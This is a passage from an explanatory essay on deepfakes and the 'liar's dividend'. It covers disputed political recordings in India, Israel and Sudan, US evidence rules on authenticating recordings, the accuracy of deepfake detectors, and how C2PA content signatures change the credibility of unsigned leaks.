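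Both a forger and an honest leaker who feared being identified would have reason to erase those traces. Distorting the voices might hide flaws in a fake or protect the person who made a real recording. Cuts could also change the meaning of a genuine conversation, even without AI. To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need the original files or testimony from someone in the room.

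Tests that rule out AI generation can still leave open whether a recording is authentic. In April 2024, an audio clip circulated in which Nara Bhuvaneswari, the wife of an Indian party leader, allegedly made offensive remarks about Dalits, members of India's most oppressed castes. NewsMeter's *Bhuvaneswari’s Audio* (2024) reports that two analyses found no AI generation, but the source was still unknown. A recording of a human mimic could also have passed those tests.

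In October 2026, Indian politicians had a similar argument over an audio clip about an alleged payment of 500 crore rupees (5 billion). *Maharashtra Politics Erupts Over Manoj Jarange's ₹500 Crore Audio Clip* (Mhamunkar, 2026) reports that a BJP politician said AI had generated the clip, and a politician from the allied party Shiv Sena called it a conspiracy to defame his party. Within two days, Maharashtra's chief minister had ordered a forensic investigation (Deccan Chronicle, *Audio Clip Row*, 2026).

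### When a prime minister could not prove he was alive

People may also doubt a recording that isn't unflattering. On March 12, 2026, during a war with Iran, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held a press conference by video. A blurry still from the video seemed to show six fingers on his right hand. Social media users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu must be dead.

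The full footage showed five fingers on each of Netanyahu's hands. Tuquero (2026) explains in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* that light on his palm had probably created the illusion of a sixth. Netanyahu had also answered reporters' questions, and several news outlets had covered the event, so a forger would have had to fool or recruit those reporters.

Netanyahu then released a video from a café in which he joked about the rumours and showed his hands. Viewers found new "errors", including coffee that didn't seem to move in its cup. X's chatbot, Grok, which had endorsed the six-finger claim, also labelled the café video a deepfake. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three expert teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and attributed the oddities to ordinary causes, such as the phone's portrait mode. When Netanyahu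 posted a third video, outdoors with members of the public, viewers pointed to a ring that vanished in some frames.

Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, said that people who learned the six-finger claim was wrong moved on to the next supposed clue. Each new video gave them more compressed frames to search. Accounts from reporters who had spoken to Netanyahu were better evidence than any of his videos, but only for people willing to trust the reporters.

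### How Sudanese people judged real recordings

In 2023 a recording leaked in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two associates expressed controversial views about the country's 2018 revolution and its leading politicians. Ardol replied that rivals had made it with AI, using public samples of the speakers' voices. Later investigations found it was authentic.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analyses 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's denial. Only 1.9 percent believed him, and 2.9 percent were uncertain. The paper labels 91.4 percent "distrusting", meaning that they distrusted Ardol's claim that the recording was fake, not the recording itself.

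The study also sorted the reasons that these commenters gave:

| Reason for rejecting Ardol's denial | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| AI could not have made the recording | 35.2% |
| Ardol should take responsibility for his words | 23.4% |
| Ardol is not trustworthy | 16.4% |
| The recording fits known facts | 7.0% |
| Ardol is too unimportant to be worth faking | 5.5% |
| His official language is ridiculous | 3.9% |
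| Other | 8.6% |

Many commenters doubted Ardol's story because they thought AI at the time couldn't produce the recording's inside jokes, local jargon and overlapping voices. A few doubted that anyone had a motive to fake it. One said that a fake might make sense if Ardol had status or influence, "But you are nothing". This is a version of "no one would fake this", but it relies on the target's obscurity rather than on how embarrassing the content is. It is also a poor argument, since the principal of Pikesville High School was targeted with a fake recording even though he was not well known.

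Sudanese people were much more doubtful about genuine footage of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. Early in the war, the army's supporters spread the rumour that he was dead and that AI had produced all evidence that he was alive. The study cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, 47.4 percent distrusted it or were unsure.

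These figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from popular comments on X and the other from a survey. The comment sample also excluded any comments with profanity, and people who comment may be more political than those who only watch. But what people wanted to believe could partly explain both patterns. Ardol's critics had reason to welcome a damaging recording, and Hemedti's enemies had reason to hope he was dead. A third of survey respondents said the news of his death had made them happy.

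### What courts ask for

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. This step, called authentication, does not depend on whether the content sounds plausible. It comes before any question about whether the speaker's words were true, including whether they count as a statement against interest.

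The simplest way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness who was present and can say that it matches what happened, such as the girl who watched her friend film the vaping video. Lawyers may also establish a chain of custody, in which everyone who held the file explains how they got it, what they did with it and whom they gave it to. They can use a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, to show that the copy in court is identical to an earlier one, but the hash will also match if the earlier copy was fake.

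Rule 901 also allows a witness who knows someone's voice to identify it on a recording. Cheap voice cloning weakens such testimony considerably, since a colleague of the Pikesville principal could have sworn in good faith that the cloned voice was his.

The opposite problem is the deepfake defence, in which a party suggests that genuine evidence might be fake. In a well-known example, the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, sued Tesla after he died in a 2018 crash while his Tesla was on Autopilot. Their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on what Autopilot could do, including remarks at a 2016 conference. Tesla replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of deepfakes.

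In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument deeply troubling. She reasoned that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by pointing out that someone could have faked the recording. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours. (Tesla settled the case in 2024.)

Tesla's argument was especially weak for the conference recording, because Musk had spoken in front of an audience. The argument would be harder to dismiss if the only evidence were an anonymous recording of a private call. In both cases, the fact that a speaker is a likely target for forgers does not show that a particular recording is forged.

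A committee advising the federal judiciary has discussed a draft Rule 901(c) that would cover claims that an item of evidence was fabricated with AI. The party making the claim would have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If it did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the usual one.

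Under this draft, Musk's fame alone should not get Tesla past the first step. The Pikesville principal, by contrast, could have pointed to traces of AI generation in the audio. It is less clear what should happen when a politician simply swears that a conversation never took place. If that were enough, a liar could easily impose the higher standard on a genuine recording, but if it were not, an innocent person who can't afford a forensic expert might struggle to challenge a fake.

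The rule had not been adopted by mid-October 2026. Judges were still considering changes to the evidence rules, and there had been few reported cases, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### How reliable are detectors?

Software that looks for signs of AI generation might seem a quicker way to settle these disputes. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Unlike most test material, these had circulated on social media, which compresses and shrinks files.

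Commercial tools did fairly well on images, and the best was right 93.5 percent of the time. Video was much harder, and none of the three commercial video detectors was right more than 77.3 percent of the time. Because 81.5 percent of the videos were fake, a program that called every video fake would have done better.

Overall accuracy hides two different kinds of mistake. The published rates imply that there were 141 fake videos and 32 genuine ones, and that three of the tools judged them as follows:

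| Tool | Fakes identified (of 141) | Genuine videos accepted (of 32) | Chance a video is genuine if the tool says "real" | Chance a video is fake if the tool says "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 117 | 13 | 70% | 58% |
| Hive Moderation | 48 | 29 | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 30 | 72% | 91% |

The last two columns assume that the video was equally likely to be real or fake before the test. AI or Not caught most of the fakes but also rejected 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Hive made the opposite mistake and accepted about two-thirds of the fakes. (The paper's text says that Hive tended to call real videos fake, but its figures indicate the reverse.)

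GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot model from OpenAI, was the most useful of the three, but a careful viewer who accepted its "real" verdict would still have a 28 percent chance of being wrong. Some of its success may have come from information online, since Lin and colleagues suggest that web searches may help such models. Fact-checkers or journalists had already verified everything in the test, whereas a newly leaked clip would have no fact-check online.

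These estimates are rough because the test included only 32 genuine videos. The test dates from September 2025, and both the detectors and the fakes have changed since then. It also didn't include audio-only clips, such as the Pikesville and Thiagarajan recordings. A detector's result is therefore a reason to investigate a clip further, but is rarely enough to settle a dispute.

### What a signed recording proves

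Another approach is to record a file's history from the start. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a record of when and how someone made or changed a file. It then adds a digital signature, a code that shows whether anyone has since altered the record.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that people still have to decide how far they trust the signer. A camera would sign footage of a hired impersonator just as it would sign footage of the real politician. A forger could also point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake.

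A missing signature does not prove that a file is fake. Many files never had one, and a signature may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) concludes that signatures can raise confidence in the recordings that carry them but cannot show whether unsigned recordings are authentic.

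That conclusion may become less comfortable if signing becomes common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes signatures in its model of the liar's dividend and works out how believable an unsigned recording would be. It assumes that forgers cannot fake a signature:

chance of being genuine = unsigned genuine recordings that pass a detector / all unsigned recordings that pass

Suppose 300 of 1,000 political recordings are fake. A detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine recordings. If none of the recordings are signed, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass, so a recording that passes has a 96 percent chance of being genuine.

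Now suppose people sign 90 percent of the genuine recordings. Only 70 genuine recordings remain unsigned, and about 67 of them pass the detector. The same 30 fakes pass too. The chance that an unsigned recording is genuine falls to 69 percent, although there are no more fakes than before. With a detector that catches only 70 percent of fakes, the fall is steeper:

| Genuine recordings that people sign | Chance that an unsigned one is genuine, better detector | Chance that an unsigned one is genuine, weaker detector |
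|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 42% |

If honest people can easily sign their recordings, a missing signature becomes a reason for suspicion, which encourages everyone to sign. The book describes this as how provenance should work, and it makes good sense for a campaign speech or a government announcement.

### What happens to secret recordings?

If an employee secretly records a boss offering a bribe, the recording's digital signature may include details about the device and the time, which could help the boss work out who made it. The employee might therefore turn signing off or remove the signature before leaking the file. As a result, recordings that expose misconduct could remain unsigned even if nearly all others were signed.

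A viewer should compare the leak with other secret recordings, not with campaign speeches. If people digitally sign 90 percent of all genuine recordings and no fakes are signed, a genuine recording is one-tenth as likely as a fake to lack a signature, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.1. But if people sign only 5 percent of genuine secret recordings, the ratio is 0.95, and the missing signature is almost no evidence against the leak.

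With the same share of fakes and the better detector, an unsigned secret recording would still have a 95 percent chance of being genuine. The real chance could be much lower, since fakes may be more common among anonymous leaks than among political recordings in general. But that would be a reason to doubt the leak whether or not other recordings were commonly signed.

Viewers may not make this distinction. Once people expect signatures, a guilty official could say that a genuine recording would have had one. This argument would sound more specific than "nothing can be trusted", and it would be correct about most recordings, though not about the kind that incriminated the official.

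A newspaper could partly solve this problem. C2PA allows someone to add a signed statement to an existing file, so editors could question the employee in confidence, examine the original and then sign the version they publish. The public would know which organisation had checked the recording without learning who made it.
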